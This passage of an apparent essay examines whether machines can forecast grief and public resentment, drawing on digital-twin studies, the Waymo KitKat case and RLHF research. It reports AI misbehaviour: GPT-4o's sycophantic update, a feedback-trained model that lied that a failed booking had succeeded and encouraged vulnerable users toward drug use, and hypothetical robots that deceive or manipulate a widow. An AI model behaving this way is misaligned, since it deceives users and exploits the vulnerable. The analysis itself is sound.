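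One measure, how much people felt a lack of control, comes close to measuring feelings. The full twins' answers correlated with people's own ratings at 0.555, against 0.105 for the demographic twins, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic twin might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels worse. That ranking could be more useful than accuracy to a robot deciding which of two owners to ask before clearing a hallway.

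Park's results look better partly because the questions were more familiar. The views a person gives on politics and religion in an interview are a good guide to her survey answers on those topics, but a much weaker guide to how she will react to an advertisement she has never seen. A better model may also have helped. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks and found that their fullest twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, whereas demographic twins agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better on the new studies, so the difference in questions probably matters more.

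Later studies have found the same pull towards the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured an individual, and finds convincing exceptions to this pattern only for some models and traits. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six recent models estimated the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from their survey profiles. The models largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups but greatly understated how much individuals vary. A model with this bias would tend to describe a desperate widow as only moderately sad.

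### From survey answers to later feelings

All of these twins answer questions about the present. Even Park's retest covers only two weeks, and its purpose was to measure how consistent people are. Correctly reporting what the widow thinks of the government, or how satisfied she is today, does not show that a twin can predict how she will feel a month after losing the coat.

Two of the experiments in Park's study came closer to this because they tested how a person's apparent intentions affect blame and how fairness affects emotional reactions. Across all five experiments, the fullest twins ranked the effects by size almost correctly but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. If the same happened in the hallway, a robot might correctly expect the widow to be angrier about carelessness than about bad luck, but greatly overestimate the difference.

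*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave simulated people a life event and measured their personalities before and after. Every model it tested got the direction of change after retirement backwards. The simulated people had no real counterparts, and the follow-up lasted only a few turns of conversation, so the paper does not establish whether their life satisfaction would recover after a major event, as real people's often does. Forecasting grief depends mostly on predicting that recovery.

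What people had said about the matter itself, or about something close to it, usually helped prediction most. Early grief predicted later grief better than age or sex did, and relatives' own answers predicted it better than experienced staff's judgement did. On the survey, interviews helped most with questions about work, religion and well-being, and earlier survey answers helped most with attitudes. Park and colleagues found that people had directly answered about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

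A machine might not need much of this interview material. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, leaving about 24 minutes of talk, the twins still got 67.1% of the survey answers right. They kept about three quarters of the gain that the full interview gave over demographics. A robot that had listened to the widow talk about her husband for 24 minutes would very likely have heard about the coat.

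## Whether resentment toward machines can be foreseen

A robot that had heard the widow talk about her husband might predict her grief, but not whether her street would turn against household robots. The street's reaction depends on people the robot has never met and on how they influence one another. After a machine killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025, the neighbourhood's grief became a political campaign within about a week.

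### The death of KitKat

KitKat, a tabby whom neighbours called the Mayor of 16th Street, had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped outside to pick up passengers. Witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then went underneath. A woman crouched by the front wheel and tried to coax him out. When she stepped back, the car drove off and a rear wheel ran over him. A bartender rushed him to a vet, but he died.

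Three days later, Waymo confirmed that its car had hit the cat, which it said had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". It sent its sympathies and promised a donation to an animal rights organisation. Footage from the shop's cameras, which came out in December, showed that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, Mission Local reported. Waymo said it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel bad or seem at fault. If so, somebody at the company did predict how she would feel, and reasonably, since she might well have blamed herself. But the prediction covered only her feelings, and some readers took the incomplete account for a lie. Concern for her also does not explain why Waymo said the cat had "darted" under the car.

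By the time of that first statement, neighbours had built a shrine of candles, flowers and tins of cat food around a tree. According to *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat*, a podcast from the local public broadcaster KQED, grief had turned to anger by the time of a rally on 4 November. The two probably overlapped from early on, because one of the first messages at the shrine combined love for KitKat with an obscenity about Waymo. During the week, people began to voice their anger in speeches and to make a demand.

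Jackie Fielder, who represents the district in the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, told the rally that she would introduce a resolution asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. Waymo needs permits from two state agencies but no permission from a city or county (KQED, 2025). SB 915, a bill to give cities more control, had failed in 2024. Mission Local found no expert on autonomous vehicles who supported the county votes. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the votes would create a "bureaucratic nightmare".

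The idea of local control spread for a while. In January 2026, San Diego's transit board voted 12–1 to ask the state to let cities decide, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). But SB 1246, which California's governor signed that September, deals with emergencies. The main provisions listed in SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) do not include a county vote. From July 2028, companies must let emergency officials move or shut down their cars remotely, and they face fines of up to $10,000 for a car that blocks an ambulance for too long. Fielder herself was among those who voted in July to support the bill while seeking amendments.

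Other failures had given the state more practical reasons to act. Stalled Waymos blocked streets during a power cut in December 2025 and again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the mayor cited both. Meanwhile, the state let Waymo expand into several more counties in August 2026, and by September it had launched in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I feel safer around a Waymo.'* (2026). In November the state ordered its cars off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones.

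Russell's prediction that a single robot cooking a cat would end the domestic robot industry looks too strong in this light. But Waymo's car killed KitKat by accident, and a family that no longer trusts its kitchen robot can return it, which people who dislike Waymo's cars cannot do.

### What a forecaster could have known

A Waymo had killed a pet in San Francisco before, in May 2023, when a test car with an employee in the driver's seat hit a small dog that had run out from behind a parked vehicle. City officials, already worried about driverless cars, said incidents were "rapidly increasing" and wanted the companies to meet more performance standards before the state approved round-the-clock taxi services (Fortune, 2023). The state approved the services that August.

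| | The dog, May 2023 | KitKat, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the animal | Its owner and probably few others | Much of a busy street |
| Who was in the driver's seat | A Waymo employee | Nobody |
| What the city had already been through | Complaints about blocked streets | The same, a pedestrian dragged by a rival's car, and a failed bill for local control |
| What followed | The state approved wider service within three months | A shrine, a rally, a resolution and national news |

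Cummings called an event like KitKat's death "100 percent foreseeable", and she was probably right about the accident. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, failed to detect a woman trapped beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Some of the politics was foreseeable too. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed a resolution supporting SB 915 in 2024. Another resolution that year, *Supporting California State Assembly Bill No. 2286*, already listed dead pets among the harms done by driverless cars.

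A forecaster could not have known which animal would die, or that there would be witnesses and a camera. Nor could anyone have foreseen that the accident would happen a few hours after an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Asked whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, she said she thought it would. A few weeks later, while people were still angry about KitKat, another Waymo ran over a dog about ten minutes away, yet the podcast still described KitKat as the most viral victim of a robotaxi. This suggests that the details of KitKat's death affected the reaction, although hindsight can make each of them seem more necessary than it was.

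Predicting that some such incident will eventually cause an uproar is easier than predicting which one will. Suppose that each pet killed by a driverless car has a 5% chance of starting a campaign, independently of the others. A forecaster who says "no campaign" after each death will be right 95% of the time. Yet the chance that at least one of 20 deaths starts a campaign is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and for 50 deaths it is 92%. Waymo could therefore have prepared for a case like KitKat's even if it couldn't have predicted that KitKat's death would be the one to cause an uproar.

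### Why people resent something that meant no harm

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment responds to the attitude behind an injury. If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show each other. Indignation is the equivalent of resentment on somebody else's behalf. People can instead take an objective attitude towards a small child, or anyone else who cannot take a full part in ordinary relationships, and try to manage or train the person without feeling resentment.

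On Strawson's account, resenting the car makes no sense because it had no attitude to KitKat. The speeches at the rally suggest that people were mostly angry with humans. Tony Delorio, a Teamsters union leader, said that Waymo follows rules because humans programmed them, "not because it cares about our kids". Justin Dole, a bar owner, said that nobody in the neighbourhood had consented to the technology. Both complained of a lack of regard. A forecaster who followed Strawson would ask what an accident seems to show about the company's attitude, and expect a misleading statement to cause resentment of its own.

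John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, thinks that when a machine causes harm, this anger will often have no proper target. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), he assumes that when somebody causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots do more work, they will cause more of this harm. But a robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers usually did not intend or foresee the particular harm, so they may not deserve it either. Danaher worries that people will then find scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

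People in the Mission blamed Waymo at once. One can reply to Danaher that a company deserves blame for ignoring a known weakness, even if it never intended harm. Fielder's complaint was closer to Danaher's worry. According to *Beloved SF cat's death fuels Waymo criticism*, she said that a human driver can get out and apologise, whereas with a Waymo "there is no one to hold accountable". A company can pay compensation and publish a statement, but this may not satisfy somebody who wants the driver to be sorry.

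It isn't clear that such a gap makes anger last longer. If the findings of the punishment experiment described earlier also apply to anger at machines, the widow might get over hers sooner because there is nobody to punish. But the people in that experiment had no regular reminder like the shrine she passes on her way to work.

People can also get angry at the machine itself. In *Could you hate a robot? And does it matter if you could?* (2021), the philosopher Helen Ryland argues that people could have hateful relationships with some robots. She is mainly concerned that this could wrong the robots, if any of them matter morally. Even if none do, the difference between hatred and resentment is important for forecasting. An apology or a repair addresses resentment about a particular act, but someone who hates a robot may not care that the manufacturer has fixed its software.

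### Experiments on blaming machines

Experiments show that some actions make people angrier when a machine does them than when a human does, but others don't. This makes resentment harder to forecast than it would be if machines always provoked more anger.

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published one of the early comparisons of how people judge humans and robots. Their participants read about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. In one version a human repairman had to decide, and in another a robot did. People expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the others, which is partly why they blamed the robot more when it did not.

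César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions across dozens of scenarios in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). Each participant read about an action by either a person or a machine. People tended to judge the machine more harshly in accidents that caused physical harm, and the person more harshly in cases of unfair treatment. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by the results. A driver who hits a cat can say it was unintentional, but that excuse helps a machine less if people don't think it has intentions.

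In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. They reacted this way because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. Strawson's account would predict this, because discrimination by a person expresses an attitude that discrimination by an algorithm does not.

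In a 2020 study of cars that a human and a machine drive together, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people who was to blame for a pedestrian's death. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. So people do not always blame machines more, even for physical harm, and a forecaster would need to know whether people will think a human could have prevented it.

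KitKat's death was a physical harm with no human driver, and these experiments suggest that people judge machines harshly in such cases. Many people did not. The top-voted comment on Mission Local's article about the video said that a taxi or an Uber might have killed the cat in the same way. The coat is harder to classify, because its loss is neither an injury nor unfair treatment. The participants were also strangers rating a short story that did not affect them. Their ratings indicate how harshly an average reader will judge a machine, but not whether anyone will still be angry enough to attend a rally a week later.

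### One act and every copy

When a Waymo runs over a cat, people learn something about every Waymo rather than about one driver, because the cars run the same software. It is reasonable for them to worry about the whole fleet, but they can be misled if they then compare it with a single human driver. Suppose that a thousand human taxi drivers kill three cats a year between them, and a thousand driverless cars kill one. The driverless cars are three times safer, but a fleet of ten thousand would kill ten cats a year, which is more than almost any human driver kills in a lifetime. If people think of the fleet as a single driver, its record will look worse as the company grows, even if the cars never become more dangerous.

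People also blame machines that share no software with the one that erred. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested this in 13 studies of failures in government services. An algorithm's mistake made participants expect mistakes from another algorithm more than an official's mistake made them expect mistakes from another official. This happened because they thought AI systems were more alike than people are. One household robot's mistake could therefore make people distrust a competitor's robot that would not have made it.

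The similarity also has an advantage, because once engineers have corrected a fault, every copy can have the correction, whereas each new human driver has to learn for himself. Whether this reduces resentment probably depends on whether people believe the engineers have corrected the fault. Ahmed Banafa, a lecturer at San Jose State University, told Mission Local that outsiders cannot know what a company means when it says it has fixed a problem.

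### Old grievances and unanswered complaints

Much of the anger at the rally was older than the accident. A union officer talked about jobs, and a transit advocate talked about the city's underfunded buses and trains. The campaign letter *Let the People Decide* added traffic congestion and the damage done by mining metals for electric cars. The sociologist Alex Hanna placed the death in a long history of technology companies using the Bay Area as a testing ground. Sydney Johnson, a KQED reporter who lives in the Mission, said people had been able to attach many different messages to KitKat's death. *Fielder Exploits Tragedy for Politics, and Possibly Profits* (2025), from the local advocacy group GrowSF, makes a similar observation and accuses Fielder of using the cat to serve the unions.

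If people react strongly to an incident because of earlier grievances, a forecaster can look for those grievances beforehand. A survey of the Mission in early October 2025 could have measured how people felt about driverless cars, rents and the technology industry, and it would have been a better guide to the public reaction than any fact about KitKat's owner. Mike Zeidan, who owns Randa's and looked after KitKat, told KQED that he was not a politician and that he would vote for more sensors under the cars if he had to vote. A machine that modelled only the person closest to the cat would have predicted a request for better engineering but not the campaign for a vote.

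The same survey would have found people who liked the cars. Jessie Wolinsky, a blind San Franciscan who has taken 644 Waymo rides, told the Los Angeles Times that they give her independence that other taxis cannot, and that she feels safer without a male driver late at night. A forecast with one number for "the public" would leave out both her view and that of the people at the shrine.

People may also resent machines more when their complaints do not reach whatever caused the harm. The woman crouching by the wheel had no driver to speak to. Kinship's *Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat Killed by Waymo Driverless Car* reports that somebody later reported the car to 311, the city's line for non-emergency complaints. A month earlier, police in nearby San Bruno had been unable to ticket a Waymo for an illegal U-turn because it had no human driver. Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest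 Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) mentions both cases and quotes a driver who objected that the companies "don't seem to be held to the same standards as us drivers".

Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and set them a target. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set thought the procedure fairest, but even those who could speak only after it was final thought the procedure fairer than those who could not speak at all. However, the experimenter was human, and nobody had lost anything. Of the three explanations, this one has the least direct evidence involving machines. The tendency to blame every copy has the most, and the evidence for the role of older grievances is largely what people said at one rally.

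### When people lose the machine itself

Companies have also caused grief by changing machines that people were attached to. They had more information in these cases than Waymo did, because the people affected were their own customers.

In February 2023 the company Luka removed erotic role play from Replika, an app whose users talk to an AI character that many treat as a friend or partner. Some users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that this feeling was associated with mourning. Eugenia Kuyda, the head of Luka, had said that the company never intended the app for erotic role play. In March she restored the feature for people who had joined before February and called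 the abrupt change "incredibly hurtful".

OpenAI made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. A few days later he added that the company had been tracking users' attachment to its models for about a year. OpenAI therefore knew about the attachment but misjudged how people would react to losing the model.

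When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, in February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice and acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With several hundred million users in total, that was still several hundred thousand people. People protested again. The percentage was a poor guide to how strongly they would react because it measured how many people used the model, not how much it meant to them.

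Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal of GPT-4o found two kinds of loss. Some users had built their work around the model, while others had formed a relationship with it. Lai argues that these private losses became a collective protest because OpenAI had taken away users' choice. People in the Mission likewise complained that nobody had asked them. A forecaster might therefore predict resentment better by asking whether people had a say in a change than by estimating how sad it will make each of them, though two cases don't establish a rule.

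### Averages and crowds

Language models can already predict some group reactions well. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that had measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants, using representative samples of Americans. A typical experiment shows people different messages and compares their answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and used these to predict each message's effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. People who tried to forecast the results did no better.

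Steffen Lippert and colleagues reported a comparable result for an experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. But forecasts can correlate highly with effects and still get their sizes wrong. GPT-4 overestimated the effects in Hewitt's collection, and Park's more recent digital twins, described earlier, exaggerated effects several times over. Waymo could probably use a model like this to predict which of two draft statements would annoy the average American more, but the model might be badly wrong about how much more.

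Forecasts of how a society will change have been much less accurate. In two tournaments reported in 2023, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to predict monthly American trends over a year, including life satisfaction, prejudice, political polarisation and the emotional tone of social media. The teams had data on past trends, but on average their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming the latest value would continue. They were also no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams with subject expertise did better, as did those that used simple models based on past data. The tournaments took place during the pandemic and before current language models, so a machine might do better today, but results from a survey experiment are not good evidence that it would.

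One important difference is that participants in a survey experiment answer alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why this matters. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other person, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first person protests alone. The average number of companions needed rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey.

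Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found something similar with real people in 2006. They let 14,341 participants listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these participants into eight separate groups. A song could become a hit in one group and not in another, and success was harder to predict than when people chose alone. But the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

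A story about a machine may spread in much the same way. KitKat's popularity, a video and an evasive statement made the story more likely to spread, just as a good song was more likely to succeed. But if a few people had reacted differently in the first days, the accident might have led only to a small shrine. More data about each resident would improve a prediction only a little, because the outcome depends partly on who hears the story first and what they do next.

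### What polls show about AI in general

Public attitudes toward AI as a whole usually change more slowly than a crowd's mood. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

The rise in concern can't be attributed to any one event. ChatGPT appeared shortly before the 2022 survey, and the following months brought new products, warnings from researchers and a lot of news about jobs and cheating. The poll does not separate their effects, and people who say they are concerned may be worried about the future without resenting any machine. The latest of these surveys took place months before KitKat died. A forecaster who repeated the previous figure each time would have been off by one point in 2022, 2024 and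 2025, and by 14 points in 2023, the only year when opinion moved much.

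## Whether machines that predict feelings treat people better

Predicting grief or public anger protects people only if the prediction changes the machine's actions for the better. A robot could predict the widow's grief exactly and still throw out the coat. It could also use the prediction to hide the loss from her or persuade her not to mind.

### Knowing without caring

In an old AI safety argument, a very intelligent machine is like a genie that understands a wish perfectly but doesn't care what the wisher meant. Understanding people is useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine will probably come to understand them. But that understanding affects its choices only through the goal it already has. In the earlier scoring example, better predictions of distress would not raise the weight *w* that the robot gives distress.

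The machine in the argument could describe its makers' wishes in detail, including their wish that they had programmed it differently, and still have no reason to act on them. Critics reply that a machine so wrong about what its makers wanted would be too stupid to be dangerous, but this machine is not wrong about that.

Designers might instead tell the machine to do what they mean. The usual objection is that they have to set its goal while it is still too limited to understand that instruction, and by the time it understands, it is already pursuing the goal they gave it. Language models have weakened this objection because they learn to represent emotions from human writing before developers train them to behave as assistants. Developers can then build on that understanding. But training still needs a signal that marks some replies as better than others, and one of the easiest to collect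 is whether people liked them.

### Lying to spare people's feelings

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing accident leaves a robot named Herbie able to read minds. Like all of Asimov's robots, he must not injure a human being, and since he can sense disappointment and hurt pride, he counts them as injuries. So he tells people what they hope to hear. He assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she secretly loves loves her too. When she learns that the man is about to marry someone else, she is far more humiliated than if Herbie had said nothing. In revenge, she presses him with a dilemma in which both answering and staying silent will hurt someone, and he breaks down.

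Unlike the coat robot, Herbie reads feelings accurately and gives them enormous weight. His mistake is to consider only how his next sentence will make someone feel. Looking further ahead would have helped him here, but it would not always make a robot honest.

Suppose the household robot has thrown out the coat and can either confess or hang a similar one from a charity shop on the hook. Confessing causes the widow a total distress of 13 over the following months. If she discovers the substitution, perhaps by checking the lining, she suffers from both the loss and the deceit, for a total of 17. If she never discovers it, she suffers nothing. A robot that minimises her expected distress will confess only if the chance of discovery is above 13/17, or about 76%, and will otherwise deceive her.

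Many people in her position would want to know the truth, even if they would never have found out otherwise. A robot that chooses actions only by how they will make people feel cannot respect that wish, no matter how far ahead it predicts, so its designers would have to give honesty separate weight.

### Why training on approval rewards flattery

Developers train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's replies and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. A rating reflects how useful a reply seems and how pleasant it is to read. When users cannot check whether advice is good, making it more pleasant may raise its rating more than making it better. Replies that agree with the user get better ratings, so training produces more of them even if the model never plans to flatter anyone.

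OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much the buttons contributed.

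OpenAI's update does show that users' approval can fail as a test. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and the company's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification has a section on how the model should not be sycophantic. The training nevertheless rewarded something else. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *30th April 2025*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

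In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a small language model with safety training would learn from user feedback. Other language models played the users and approved or disapproved of its replies, and the researchers trained the model on this feedback over repeated rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

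In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Recognising who would welcome bad advice is a form of theory of mind, and it made the model treat those people worse.

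Average ratings would hide this behaviour. If encouragement raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 40% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by only one percentage point, which would look to the developer like a slight improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often missed the behaviour, and adding ordinary safety data to the training helped little. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking.

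Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance which ones would reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The models had up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model might recognise vulnerable users more easily, though its developers might also have better safeguards.

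### Feedback after the consequences

Hindsight feedback is a person's judgement of an action given after its consequences are known. Waiting months for the consequences of every reply would make training very slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. Their chatbot advises shoppers, and training works as follows:

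1. A simulated customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three models.
2. The customer decides which one to buy, if any.
3. A second language model, which serves as a world model, works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer learns the result and only then judges the chatbot's service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice that people judge well at that point.

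In ordinary RLHF, the customer gives a rating straight after the conversation and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Let *U*(*s*) be its value to the customer if the facts are *s*, *b*(*s*) the probability that the customer gives those facts after the conversation, and *P*(*s*) the probability that the world model gives them. In simplified form,

rating with foresight = Σ *b*(*s*) · *U*(*s*) and rating with hindsight = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*).

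Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. If a model lacks 8K but the chatbot convinces the customer that it is 90% likely to have it, the rating with foresight is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The rating with hindsight is −1. The chatbot's words can change *b* but not *P*, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its hindsight rating.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service on a scale from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. True utility was at most 1 for a good purchase, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the requirements.

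| Training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first column would have preferred the worse chatbot.

The method also tolerates some errors in the simulation. In tests with simulated shoppers, one chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight training raised this to 0.18 when a large world model simulated the outcomes, and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model did. Random errors in the simulation make the feedback noisier but do not reward the chatbot for deceiving shoppers.

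Simulating grief would be much harder, because there is no equivalent of the product table that shows whether a television has 8K to show how the widow will feel in April. If the world model wrongly assumes that widows stop caring about such coats within a week, training will teach the robot to throw the coats out. What the robot says may also affect her later feelings directly, whereas the shop chatbot's words mattered only by influencing what the customer bought. Hindsight also exposes a lie only if the simulated person finds out, so a simulated widow who never notices the substitute coat will give the robot a good rating for it.

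The simulation also has to run for long enough. If each later week counts *γ* times as much as the week before, and the most and least a week can be worth differ by 1, stopping after week *N* can distort the comparison between two replies by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* at 0.9, the limit is 9 if the simulation covers only the week of the conversation (*N* = 0), about 3.1 if it covers ten more weeks, and about 0.05 if it covers fifty more. A robot that had to learn how its actions affect mourning would therefore need simulations covering most of a year. The earlier evidence on grief gives little reason to trust simulations that far ahead.

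### What a month with a chatbot does

Some of an assistant's emotional effects can appear only over several conversations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

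On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain both changes. Comparisons between the versions are more reliable. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. But people spent longer with the expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Because the voice affected how long people talked, adjusting for time makes this comparison less reliable than a simple randomised one.

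Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

None of these results shows whether people who enjoyed their first conversations did better or worse by the end of the month. The closest evidence is that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, so a warm reaction does not reliably indicate a good outcome. Dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence at the end, which suggests that developers should ask new users whether they feel distressed without the chatbot, as well as whether they like it. Asking after the first conversation would probably be too early. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot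 Use* (2025), a three-week trial of Replika, cites research suggesting that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot.

### Persuasion without understanding

Machines can change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. People's agreement with a political position rose by 4.6 percentage points more after a chat with an AI than after a chat with an elite debater. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

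The AI may have been more persuasive in the political conversations because it made more claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be a simpler explanation than that it understood listeners better than the canvassers did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

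This evidence is about group averages. Understanding may have helped the AI choose its claims, but a machine can also persuade many people by giving them a lot of reasons, some of which will suit each listener. To demonstrate understanding, it would have to predict before a conversation whose mind it would change and by how much, and its average success does not show that it could. The result also means that a machine might strongly influence people without the detailed models of their minds that some researchers want to keep out of machines.

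Listeners were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of its claims were inaccurate as when many were. A rating given at the end of the conversation would therefore do little to discourage a persuader from making things up.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating. If a machine measured its influence at the end of a conversation, it would greatly overestimate how much it had changed people, though repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect.

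### Making a forecast come true

Suppose the robot predicts that by spring the widow will not mind losing the coat. It then mentions every few days that keeping a dead man's clothes is unhealthy, until she agrees and asks it to throw the coat out. Its forecast was correct and she is content, but the robot made the forecast come true by changing her.

Scoring a machine on the accuracy of its forecasts can encourage it to make people's feelings more predictable. When it correctly gives actions a 30% chance of upsetting someone, its average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. It could get a perfect score of zero by making sure that nobody is upset, or that everybody is, and predicting that outcome. A test of forecasting should therefore not reward the machine for its score, although this means the machine can't learn directly from its mistakes.

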